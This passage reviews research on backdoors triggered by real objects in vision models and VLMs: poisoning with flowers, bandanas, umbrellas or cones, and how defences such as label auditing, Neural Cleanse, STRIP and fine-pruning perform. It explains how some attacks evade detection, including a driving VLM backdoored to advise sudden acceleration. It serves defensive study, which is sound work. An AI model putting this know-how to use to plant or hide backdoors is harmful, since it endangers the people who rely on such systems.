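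Both methods assume that a trigger activates different neurons from an ordinary picture. Wenger and colleagues found a large overlap, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between activations for clean and trigger photographs. They suggest that real objects, unlike arbitrary digital patterns, resemble features the network already uses for ordinary photographs.

The high poisoning ratio may matter just as much. Both methods look for a minority of odd images within a class, but about three quarters of the photographs labelled as the target person were poisoned, so the clean photographs were the minority. This would help explain why Activation Clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%. If that rate has its usual meaning, the share of clean photographs flagged, then the method flagged clean photographs more often than poisoned ones.

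Results with digital triggers are similar. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Spectral Signatures on pictures of ten dog breeds, with 720 poisoned and 800 clean pictures in the target class. The defence caught 20% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking at random. An attacker who needs a high poisoning ratio to make an object work as a trigger may therefore defeat these methods unintentionally, whatever the object looks like.

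Catching some of the poisoned images may achieve very little. Write *r* for the poisoning ratio, *d* for the share of poisoned images that the developer removes and *f* for the share of clean images removed by mistake. The new poisoning ratio is

*r*(1 − *d*) / (*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)).

For the bandana, *r* is 0.25 and Spectral Signatures gives a *d* of 0.45. Even with no false alarms, the ratio falls only to 15.5%, still within the range that Wenger and colleagues say is enough for an attack. If the method removes clean photographs at the same rate, the ratio doesn't change. When the researchers removed the flagged photographs and retrained from scratch, the ASR fell by less than 2%.

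### Before training: checking the labels

Most object attacks, including VSSC, rely on wrong labels, which a developer can look for without knowing anything about the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues automated this search with a VLM. For each class, a language model writes questions that check whether a picture matches its label, such as whether the object is designed to fly for "airplane". The VLM answers these and two general questions about what the picture shows. The picture's score is the share of answers that fit the label, and the developer removes any picture that scores below 0.5.

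The table shows average results for six attacks with digital triggers.

| Pictures | Poisoned pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.91% | 2.75% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes) | 99.94% | 1.55% |
| Dog breeds (10 classes) | 98.68% | 4.12% |

The type of trigger made almost no difference. On dog pictures, the lowest detection rate for any attack was 97.5%. Zhu and colleagues also retrained a network on the cleaned CIFAR-10 pictures, which cut the average ASR from 98% to 1.6% while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

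If the rates for dogs held for the VSSC training set at 5% poisoning, the check would catch 962 of the 975 poisoned pictures. The poisoning ratio would fall from 5% to about 0.07%, and the developer would lose only about 760 of the 18,525 good pictures.

However, nobody seems to have measured those rates on VSSC's pictures. Wang and colleagues cite VDC in the VSSC paper, and two of them also worked on the VDC paper, but they didn't test it as a defence. There is no obvious reason why a flower would stop a VLM from recognising a beagle, but an edit that covers or distorts the dog might.

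The method also has limits that better VLMs won't entirely remove. It can't detect clean-label poisoning, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because those labels are correct. It would also work poorly on the faces of private individuals, since a VLM can't recognise an employee unless the developer supplies a reference photograph. It is also slow, because asking six questions about each of 19,500 dog pictures requires 117,000 answers, though a developer has to do this only once.

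### During training: stopping the network from learning the trigger

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses the fact that the loss on poisoned images often falls sooner than the loss on clean ones, because a fixed pattern is easy to learn. It doesn't require the developer to have any trusted data. ABL picks out the images with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the network to unlearn what it learned from them.

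In the tests by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, ABL cut the attack success rate of the fixed BadNets grid to 1.9%. The rate stayed at 64.72% for the red flower and 73.85% for the harness, while clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 82.93% and 81.87% respectively. A varied object probably takes longer to learn than a fixed grid, so fewer of the poisoned images stand out early in training. Counting how many poisoned images ABL picked out would test this explanation. Variety can't be the only problem, because ABL also left the success rate of BppAttack's faint colour change at 91%.

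A newer method, PDB, makes no assumption about what the attacker's trigger looks like. The developer plants a second, harmless backdoor during training and adds its trigger to every picture the deployed model classifies, to override the attacker's. In a 2025 review of defences, Abad and colleagues found that PDB was among the best methods on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-100. That result did not hold on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of ordinary photographs. None of the review's five test attacks uses a real object as the trigger, so how well PDB works against a flower or a harness is still unknown.

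### After training: detecting a backdoor in the network

For each class, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that makes the network choose that class, then compares the patterns' sizes. A backdoor should act as a shortcut to its target class, so that class should need an unusually small pattern.

Write *L* for the size of the pattern that one class needs, *M* for the median size over all classes, and *D* for the median distance of the sizes from *M*. The anomaly index is

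|*L* − *M*| / (1.48 × *D*),

and a score above 2 for a class with a small pattern counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose five classes need patterns of 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. *M* is 90 and *D* is 10, so the first class scores 70/14.8, or 4.7, and the method flags the network. If the first class needs 70 pixels instead of 20, its score is only 1.4. A backdoor that responds to an object of varying size, shape and position may have no tiny pattern that activates it, in which case the target class looks much like the rest.

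This fits most of the results on faces. Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of 60 backdoored networks. Six of those had the dot stickers, which are bright and look much the same in every photograph, and none had the bandana. But it also missed every network with a tattoo, even though the tattoos were also small and consistent, so size and variety don't fully explain the pattern. Each trigger was tested on only ten networks, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 28%.

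Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on their tennis-ball and book backdoors. It missed the backdoors in networks trained on edited pictures, which scored 1.7 and 1.6. Networks trained on entirely generated pictures scored 4.5 for the tennis ball and 2.2 for the book. Yang and colleagues think the backdoor was easier to find in these networks because the objects in generated pictures were larger.

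Size is a doubtful explanation, since Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small patterns. The generated pictures also produced stronger backdoors in the digital test, and a network that responds to almost any book may need a smaller pattern to activate the backdoor. An index based on only five classes is also unstable, because one class with an odd score can change it a lot, so the 2.2 is weak evidence either way.

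In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues recommend methods that examine cause and effect inside the network. They consider SODA, which estimates how much individual neurons contribute to a classification, better suited to semantic triggers than filtering inputs or removing patches.

### Searching a collection of real objects

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* describes a method designed to identify wearable triggers. The developer needs the network and some clean face photographs, but no poisoned ones.

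The first stage resembles Neural Cleanse. For a suspected target class *t*, the method searches for a pattern *v* that minimises the average over clean images *x* of

ℓ(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + *a* × TV(*v*) + *b* × ‖*v*‖.

The first term is small when the pattern makes the network output *t*. TV(*v*) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches of colour over speckle. ‖*v*‖ adds up the sizes of the changes, which keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole face. The weights *a* and *b* set how much these last two terms matter.

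The result might be a greenish smear across the eyes, not a wearable object. The second stage compares the smear with pictures of real accessories and finds the position and size at which each accessory matches it best. It then pastes each accessory onto clean faces in that position and measures how often the network classifies them as *t*. The accessories with the highest rates are the likely triggers.

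The first stage mainly saves work. Without it, a developer with 50 accessories, 20 positions and 5 sizes to try would have to test 5,000 combinations for each class instead of 50.

The researchers trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different hat, mask, bow tie, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as its trigger. They searched 50 similar accessories, which did not include the exact items used in the attacks. The table gives the share of networks for which one of the five top-ranked objects matched the real trigger in kind and colour.

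| Search | Two-stage method | Trying every position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 accessories | 74% | 56% |
| 50 accessories and 101 other objects | 68% | 38% |
| Triggers made of two accessories | 20% | 0% |

Finding an object that activates the backdoor is easier than identifying the actual trigger. With 50 accessories, the method succeeded in 92% of the networks, finding an accessory that activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time. For networks with two-accessory triggers, the figure was 80%, but there were only ten of them.

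Deciding whether a network had a backdoor proved harder. The researchers compared ten clean networks with ten backdoored ones and flagged a network if any one accessory fooled it more than 80% of the time. They report catching 94% of the backdoored networks, though a single count of ten networks can't give that percentage. They also flagged half of the clean ones. A randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 82% of the time.

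The researchers interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, which is plausible. A network may learn from ordinary photographs that a moustache usually means one particular person. That is a security problem for a door lock even if nobody planted the backdoor, but a flagged network isn't good evidence of an attack.

The test was also easier than a real one, because software pasted the accessories onto the faces in both training and testing, and the network was DeepID, a 2014 design. If the developer's collection lacks the attacker's exact accessory, the method depends on a similar one activating the backdoor. Almost no other sunglasses activated it in the main face experiment by Wenger and colleagues, so a developer without the exact pair could have missed that backdoor.

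### After training: repairing the network

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods on their dog-breed networks:

- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, then trains the network further on those images.
- **Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP)** changes the neurons' weights slightly and removes the neurons whose changes do the most damage.
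- **DDE** removes neurons whose activations have a suspicious distribution, as if the network had seen two different kinds of image.
- **i-BAU** repeatedly searches for image changes that cause errors and trains the network to resist them.

All except DDE use some trusted clean images.

| Defence | Red flower: ASR | Red flower: clean accuracy | Harness: ASR | Harness: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
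| None | 95.65% | 89.20% | 89.69% | 90.13% |
| DDE | 87.79% | 87.33% | 86.77% | 89.47% |
| ANP | 16.22% | 82.00% | 60.15% | 85.73% |
| Fine-pruning | 18.39% | 80.67% | 26.46% | 79.47% |
| i-BAU | 16.39% | 81.87% | 1.38% | 79.20% |

The three methods that use trusted data sharply reduced the attack's success in five of six cases. DDE hardly affected it. ANP's weak result and i-BAU's very strong result on the harness are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues give only one figure for each combination of defence and object. Repeating the tests on several networks would show whether the object or the particular network caused the difference.

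Backdoors triggered by objects were harder to remove than those with digital triggers. ANP reduced the attack success rate of all eight digital attacks to below 9%, and i-BAU reduced it to below 6%. ANP and fine-pruning assume that a backdoor depends on neurons the network can spare. If those neurons also help the network recognise ordinary objects such as flowers and collars, removing them harms the network more and may not eliminate the backdoor.

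The repairs lowered accuracy. i-BAU raised the harness network's error rate on clean pictures from 10% to 21%, and the network did even worse on pictures with the trigger. It almost never mistook a dog in a harness for a Maltese, but it named the right breed only 51% of the time. An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than one in particular, would still benefit from the harness. Some of these errors may be due to the editing software, which could have made the dogs harder to recognise.

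All these ASRs come from digital tests. Real flowers activated the undefended backdoor less often than generated ones, so the same is probably true of a repaired network, but a defender would still want to test the repaired network with a real flower.

Repairs worked less well for Yang and colleagues, who found that the tennis-ball and book backdoors survived fine-pruning even after they removed many filters, which are groups of weights that respond to particular visual features. They describe only the pruning, but fine-pruning normally also includes further training on clean images. If they skipped that step, the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results suggests that much of the repair's effect comes from the extra training.

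They also tested neural attention distillation (NAD), in which the developer trains a copy of the network on a small clean set, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each picture as the copy.

| Training pictures | ASR after NAD | Clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Book, edited | 40% | 92% |
| Tennis ball, edited | 62% | 92% |
| Book, generated | 90% | 99.9% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 78% | 99.9% |

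On the edited pictures, neural attention distillation (NAD) roughly halved the attack success rate for the book, with little loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues call NAD effective for these pictures, but a backdoor that works 40% to 62% of the time is still dangerous.

Larger datasets may be harder to defend. When Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences in over 3,000 experiments, i-BAU and NAD badly damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Only Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the training data before training, brought the ASR down to about 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. Published tests rarely reveal such failures, because over 73% of the 183 defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K.

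### At use: screening each picture

STRIP checks each incoming image by blending it with several random clean images and measuring how much the network's predictions vary. A strong digital trigger remains visible in the blends, so the predictions stay the same, whereas they change from blend to blend for an ordinary image.

The usual measure of that mixture is entropy. If the network gives class *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

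−(sum of *p*ᵢ × log₂ *p*ᵢ over all classes).

The entropy of the network's prediction is 0 bits when one class gets all the probability and about 3.3 bits when ten classes share it equally. STRIP flags pictures whose predictions have unusually low entropy.

When STRIP blends a photograph with other images, real objects lose contrast and become hard to recognise, so the classifier's predictions for a face in a bandana vary as they do for any other face. Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to flag 5% of clean photographs, and it caught 11% to 41% of those with a trigger. This is better than chance but not very useful for controlling entry to a building. With 1,000 visitors a day, the system would raise about 50 false alarms, and somebody wearing the attacker's sunglasses would still get past STRIP 59% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found that pictures with a tennis ball or a book had similar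 prediction entropy to clean pictures.

Other ways of cleaning the input have similar limits. Blur and compression do little against large objects. Abbasi and colleagues say that removing patches is often ineffective against semantic triggers because they look like a natural part of the scene.

A more promising option is to have a VLM check the classifier's answer against the picture, as VDC does with training labels. This could also catch clean-label attacks, because the network's answer is wrong if it calls a beagle a Maltese, however the attacker labelled the training data. The check would be slow, and if VDC's false alarm rate for dogs carried over, it would flag about 4% of correct answers. A developer could limit it to the most important decisions.

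### What a defender can do now

Developers should record who supplied each picture and who labelled it. These records make it easier to remove poisoned pictures once some have been found, though not to find them in the first place. If a check turns up three mislabelled dogs next to red flowers and all three came from one contractor, the developer can set aside everything from that contractor. Spectral Signatures, by comparison, found fewer than half of the poisoned faces. Abbasi and colleagues recommend provenance checks against semantic triggers, but the support for them is mainly practical reasoning, not experiments with objects. The checks also do little for pictures collected from anonymous websites.

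**Auditing the labels** has the strongest evidence against attacks that use wrong labels. A small random sample can reveal the problem, and VDC's results suggest that software can then find nearly all the other poisoned pictures. By comparing the flagged pictures, the developer can see whether they share an object and a wrong label. An audit won't catch attacks whose poisoned pictures are correctly labelled.

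**A developer can test whether ordinary objects change the answer** by photographing several dogs with and without a flower, a harness, a ball and so on, and checking whether any object pushes the answers towards one class. Ten photographs per object would often be enough. If a real flower activates the backdoor 65% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least four of ten photographs of other breeds will be classified as "Maltese". In a clean network with 15 breeds and an error rate of 11%, the chance of four or more being assigned to the same wrong class is about one in 100,000 if the errors are evenly spread. Real errors cluster more than that, so the photographs without the object are needed for comparison.

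The hard part is guessing the object, but a defender can use the attacker's methods for choosing one. GPT-4's list of 14 objects for the food pictures included both triggers that Wang and colleagues later used, and testing the whole list would take 140 photographs with the objects and 140 without. But asking GPT-4 again might produce a different list, and the face networks in the accessory study show that clean networks can also fail this kind of test.

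Fine-pruning and i-BAU both show that further training on clean images can greatly weaken an object backdoor. Wenger and colleagues didn't test fine-pruning because they thought a developer in their scenario wouldn't have a trusted set of clean images. That is a fair assumption for a huge dataset from the web, but less so for a small one. Their face experiments used only a few hundred clean photographs, and a company could take that many of its own staff. It could then discard the suspect photographs and retrain from a pretrained network it trusts, which would avoid the backdoor rather than just weaken it.

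After any repair, the developer should measure clean accuracy again and repeat the object test. Published results are a poor substitute, since Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defence papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

The trusted set should include correctly labelled images that contain common objects, such as photographs of several breeds next to flowers, so that the object is less predictive of any one class. The evidence for this is indirect and suggests that it helps only partly. In the face study, eyeglasses in the clean photographs reduced accidental activations, but the attacker's own sunglasses still triggered the backdoor.

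## Do the results hold for detectors, face verification and driving systems?

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, which give each picture a single label. Many camera systems produce more complicated output, so researchers define a successful attack differently for each type of system.

| System | Output | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | A box around each object, with a class and a confidence score | The box vanishes or gets the target class |
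| Face verification | Whether two photographs show the same person | The network matches a person with the trigger to the target person |
| Lane detector | Points along each lane line | The lines vanish, or the points land where the attacker wants them |
| Driving VLM | Written advice on what the car should do | The advice contains the dangerous action |

Success rates for different systems are hard to compare because the unit being scored differs. If a trigger makes a detector miss two of the three objects in a photograph, a detector study counts two successes and one failure, while a driving vision-language model gives only one answer per photograph.

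### Making objects vanish or change class

Wang and colleagues tested their VSSC trigger on YOLOv4, a widely used detector, using a public image dataset with 20 object classes. They used diffusion editing to add a lemon or a beach ball to 10% of the training images. In one version of the attack, the altered labels shrank every bounding box to zero size so that the detector would miss the objects. In the other, the altered labels changed every object's class to aeroplane. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), including results from digital and recapture tests on a second detector, Faster R-CNN.

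| Detector and test | Vanishing: lemon | Vanishing: beach ball | Relabelling: lemon | Relabelling: beach ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, digital | 96.45% | 97.61% | 81.46% | 84.76% |
| YOLOv4, recapture | 98.74% | 95.36% | 79.83% | 73.44% |
| YOLOv4, real object | 97.89% | 98.62% | 69.72% | 73.79% |
| Faster R-CNN, digital | 70.13% | 61.22% | 87.83% | 89.10% |
| Faster R-CNN, recapture | 59.24% | 58.82% | 94.12% | 89.38% |

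Real trigger objects made YOLOv4 miss other objects as reliably as generated ones did. The relabelling attack did 11 to 12 points worse with real triggers, a smaller drop than the 20 points for the red flower on the dog classifier at the same poisoning ratio.

The real-object rates match whole numbers out of 142 for the lemon and 145 for the beach ball, so the 100 photographs with each trigger probably contained about that many objects to attack. The detector still found only three objects with the lemon and two with the beach ball. It might have missed some of the others anyway, since no detector finds everything. Counting the objects it missed without the trigger would show how many.

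Wang and colleagues explain the lower rates for relabelling by how YOLO detectors learn. For a picture 416 pixels wide, YOLOv4 produces 10,647 candidate boxes. Only a handful fit a real object closely, and the rest serve as examples of background. To make an object vanish, an attack only has to make the detector treat it as background, and each picture provides thousands of examples of that. Relabelling requires a box with the right position and size but the wrong class, and only the few well-fitting boxes can serve as examples for that.

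The results on Faster R-CNN, which trains on a sample of candidate boxes that limits the share of background, fit this explanation. At 10% poisoning, relabelling was easier than vanishing. At 20%, which was easier depended on the object. *CIS-BA* found vanishing slightly harder even on two YOLO detectors, and suggests this is because a detector often proposes several boxes for one object, all of which the attack must suppress.

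### When an object gets two labels

A detector can output two boxes around the same pedestrian, one labelled "person" and the other "aeroplane". Under the usual success rate, this is a successful attack, but a car that still detects a person may brake.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, measured how often this happens. They trained three detectors on COCO, a large public dataset of everyday scenes, using an earlier relabelling attack with a patch as its trigger. The attack success rate was above 99% on all three, but the detectors still gave the correct label to between 45% and 76% of the objects with the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues cut this to about 3% or less with their own attack, which requires control of the training process and not just the data.

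The VSSC results may include such double labels. At 20% poisoning, the detector gave the wrong label to 77% of the objects when real lemons were present, yet its mean average precision on the same photographs, measured against the correct labels, was 38%. Mean average precision isn't the percentage of objects labelled correctly, so it doesn't show how many objects had both labels.

### Face verification with real glasses and bandanas

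A face verification network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, here 512, and two photographs match if their lists are close enough. The backdoor has to give anyone wearing the trigger a list close enough to the target person's to match.

Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of a training set of about 500,000 photographs, or roughly 5,000. They then photographed volunteers with the real objects.

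| Trigger in the training images | Digital ASR | Real-object ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Bandana, generated | 98.98% | 91.64% |
| Green glasses, generated | 91.07% | 80.52% |
| Chessboard patch | 84.79% | 68.78% |
| Green glasses, pasted | 91.30% | 63.31% |

The weakest digital results suggest that a trigger with no effect would score about 49%. Measured from that baseline, the real bandana achieved about 84% of the possible improvement, the generated glasses 62%, the patch 39% and the pasted glasses 28%. The ranking is the same as for the raw scores, but the gaps are much wider. Testing a network without a backdoor on the same volunteers would give a more reliable baseline.

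The bandana's higher rate may simply reflect how much of the face it covers, and nobody tested a pasted bandana for comparison.

The test fills a gap left by Wenger and colleagues' face study, which tested only people who appeared in the training data. Here the training faces came from the web, so the volunteers were almost certainly not among them, and the backdoor still worked.

### An arrangement of objects as the trigger

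The trigger in *CIS-BA* (December 2025) is a person under an umbrella. The backdoor activates only when the bounding boxes of the two objects are in the right positions relative to each other, so neither object triggers it alone. COCO already contains suitable scenes, so the attacker changes only the labels, in 1,779 of 118,287 training images (1.5%).

The researchers filmed people with umbrellas in different lighting, from all sides and from up to 17 metres away. The attack's success rate, averaged across six videos, was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and on whether the attack was meant to hide the person from the detector or have them labelled a "stop sign". The backdoor's training images were real photographs of many people and umbrellas, so it did not have to transfer from synthetic objects to real ones.

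The sample is smaller than the frame count suggests. The six videos have 5,880 frames, but at 60 frames a second they last about 98 seconds in total, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Three more videos with changing poses used only two people and two umbrellas. In those videos, when the umbrella was in the wrong position, the backdoor still activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% in the worst case.

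These rates leave out a more obvious kind of accident, in which ordinary pedestrians set off the backdoor by carrying umbrellas. In a routine test, the backdoor lowered the detectors' overall accuracy by at most 0.9 points, because pedestrians with umbrellas are rare in COCO. A developer who tested the detector separately on pictures of rainy streets would notice that it fails to detect people.

*CIS-BA* reports that the backdoor evaded three defences. One defence overlays parts of other pictures on each object. It caught only 5 of 30 cases where a person was relabelled and 1 of 30 where a person vanished, probably because the overlay breaks up the arrangement that triggers the backdoor. None of the three defences checks the training labels, where a person marked "stop sign" is an obvious mistake. A missing box is harder to spot because annotators often overlook objects.

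### Lane positions and driving advice

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (August 2025) used a diffusion model to add mud patches or traffic cones to 10% of the training pictures. In one version of the attack, the trigger shifts every lane line sideways by 60 pixels. A point counts as a success if it lands within 20 pixels of the false position.

On the lane detector LaneATT, generated mud had an ASR of 74% for this shift. Real cones had an ASR of 57% on 100 photographs taken by day and night on closed roads. Because the triggers differ, the 17-point difference can't be attributed solely to the change from generated to real objects. Simulated rain, blur and partial covering lowered the 57% to between 45% and 49%, a larger drop than the study's word "slight" suggests.

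An older study, *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024), put a backdoor in a driving VLM to change its advice. It assumed that the attacker supplies the finished model. Given 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, the model advised the car to accelerate suddenly in 92% of them (95% interval 85% to 96%). That is slightly above the digital rate, which the paper reports as both 83.3% and 89.5%. The study tested only written advice about photographs, not a moving car.

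A crude backdoor is also easier to notice when the model gives written answers. When every poisoned answer used the same sentence, the model gave the dangerous advice for 35% to 83% of ordinary street pictures, which a routine test would catch. When the poisoned answers varied to suit each picture, the rate fell to about 1% or less.

Later work on driving VLMs uses other triggers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections, and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with a change of language in the text.

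### Which lessons carry over from classifiers?

The benefit of varying the trigger during training carries over best. *DETOUR* (April 2026) tested it on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The researchers first trained DETR with a meaningless patch in one corner, then moved the patch around the test pictures. The success rate averaged 5.9% over all positions. When training alternated the same patch between two positions, the average rose to between 17% and 47%.

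The main attack in *DETOUR* uses pictures of a mug from many angles, at many sizes and positions, as its trigger. Its success rate averaged 91% over six attack goals and all positions, compared with 21% for a patch that stayed in one place during training. The two attacks differ in both the trigger object and the variety of positions, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Software inserted the mug into the test pictures, so the 91% doesn't measure success with a physical mug in the scene. The attacker also controlled the training and poisoned 30% to 70% of the images. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already varied the trigger's size to imitate distance, and reports that its attack also worked on real scenes.

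Natural objects also work as triggers in every kind of system tested, but there is less evidence that they work because they are natural. In the face verification test, pasted glasses were slightly less effective when tested with real glasses than a paper chessboard was.

The drop from digital to real tests depends much more on the task. It was close to zero for vanishing objects and the red balloon, but 7 to 12 points for the generated face triggers and relabelled objects. A digital test of one kind of output therefore poorly predicts how a real trigger will affect another. Dunnett and colleagues, citing earlier work on traffic signs, warn that detector backdoors trained on synthetic triggers often generalise badly to physical ones.

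Defences vary just as much in how well they work. Further training on 3,000 clean pictures cut the driving VLM's success rate to almost zero when the trigger was a football. Ni and colleagues consider this impractical for companies that buy models, although a company that adapts a model to its own cameras would do similar training anyway. On the lane detector, 50 rounds of further training on clean data lowered the success rate only from 74% to 64%. Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer lowered the rate to 16%, but also cut clean accuracy from 74% to 21%. A VLM asked to look for anything unusual flagged only 6% of the pictures with cones and 3% of those with mud, as one might expect, since both are normal on a road.
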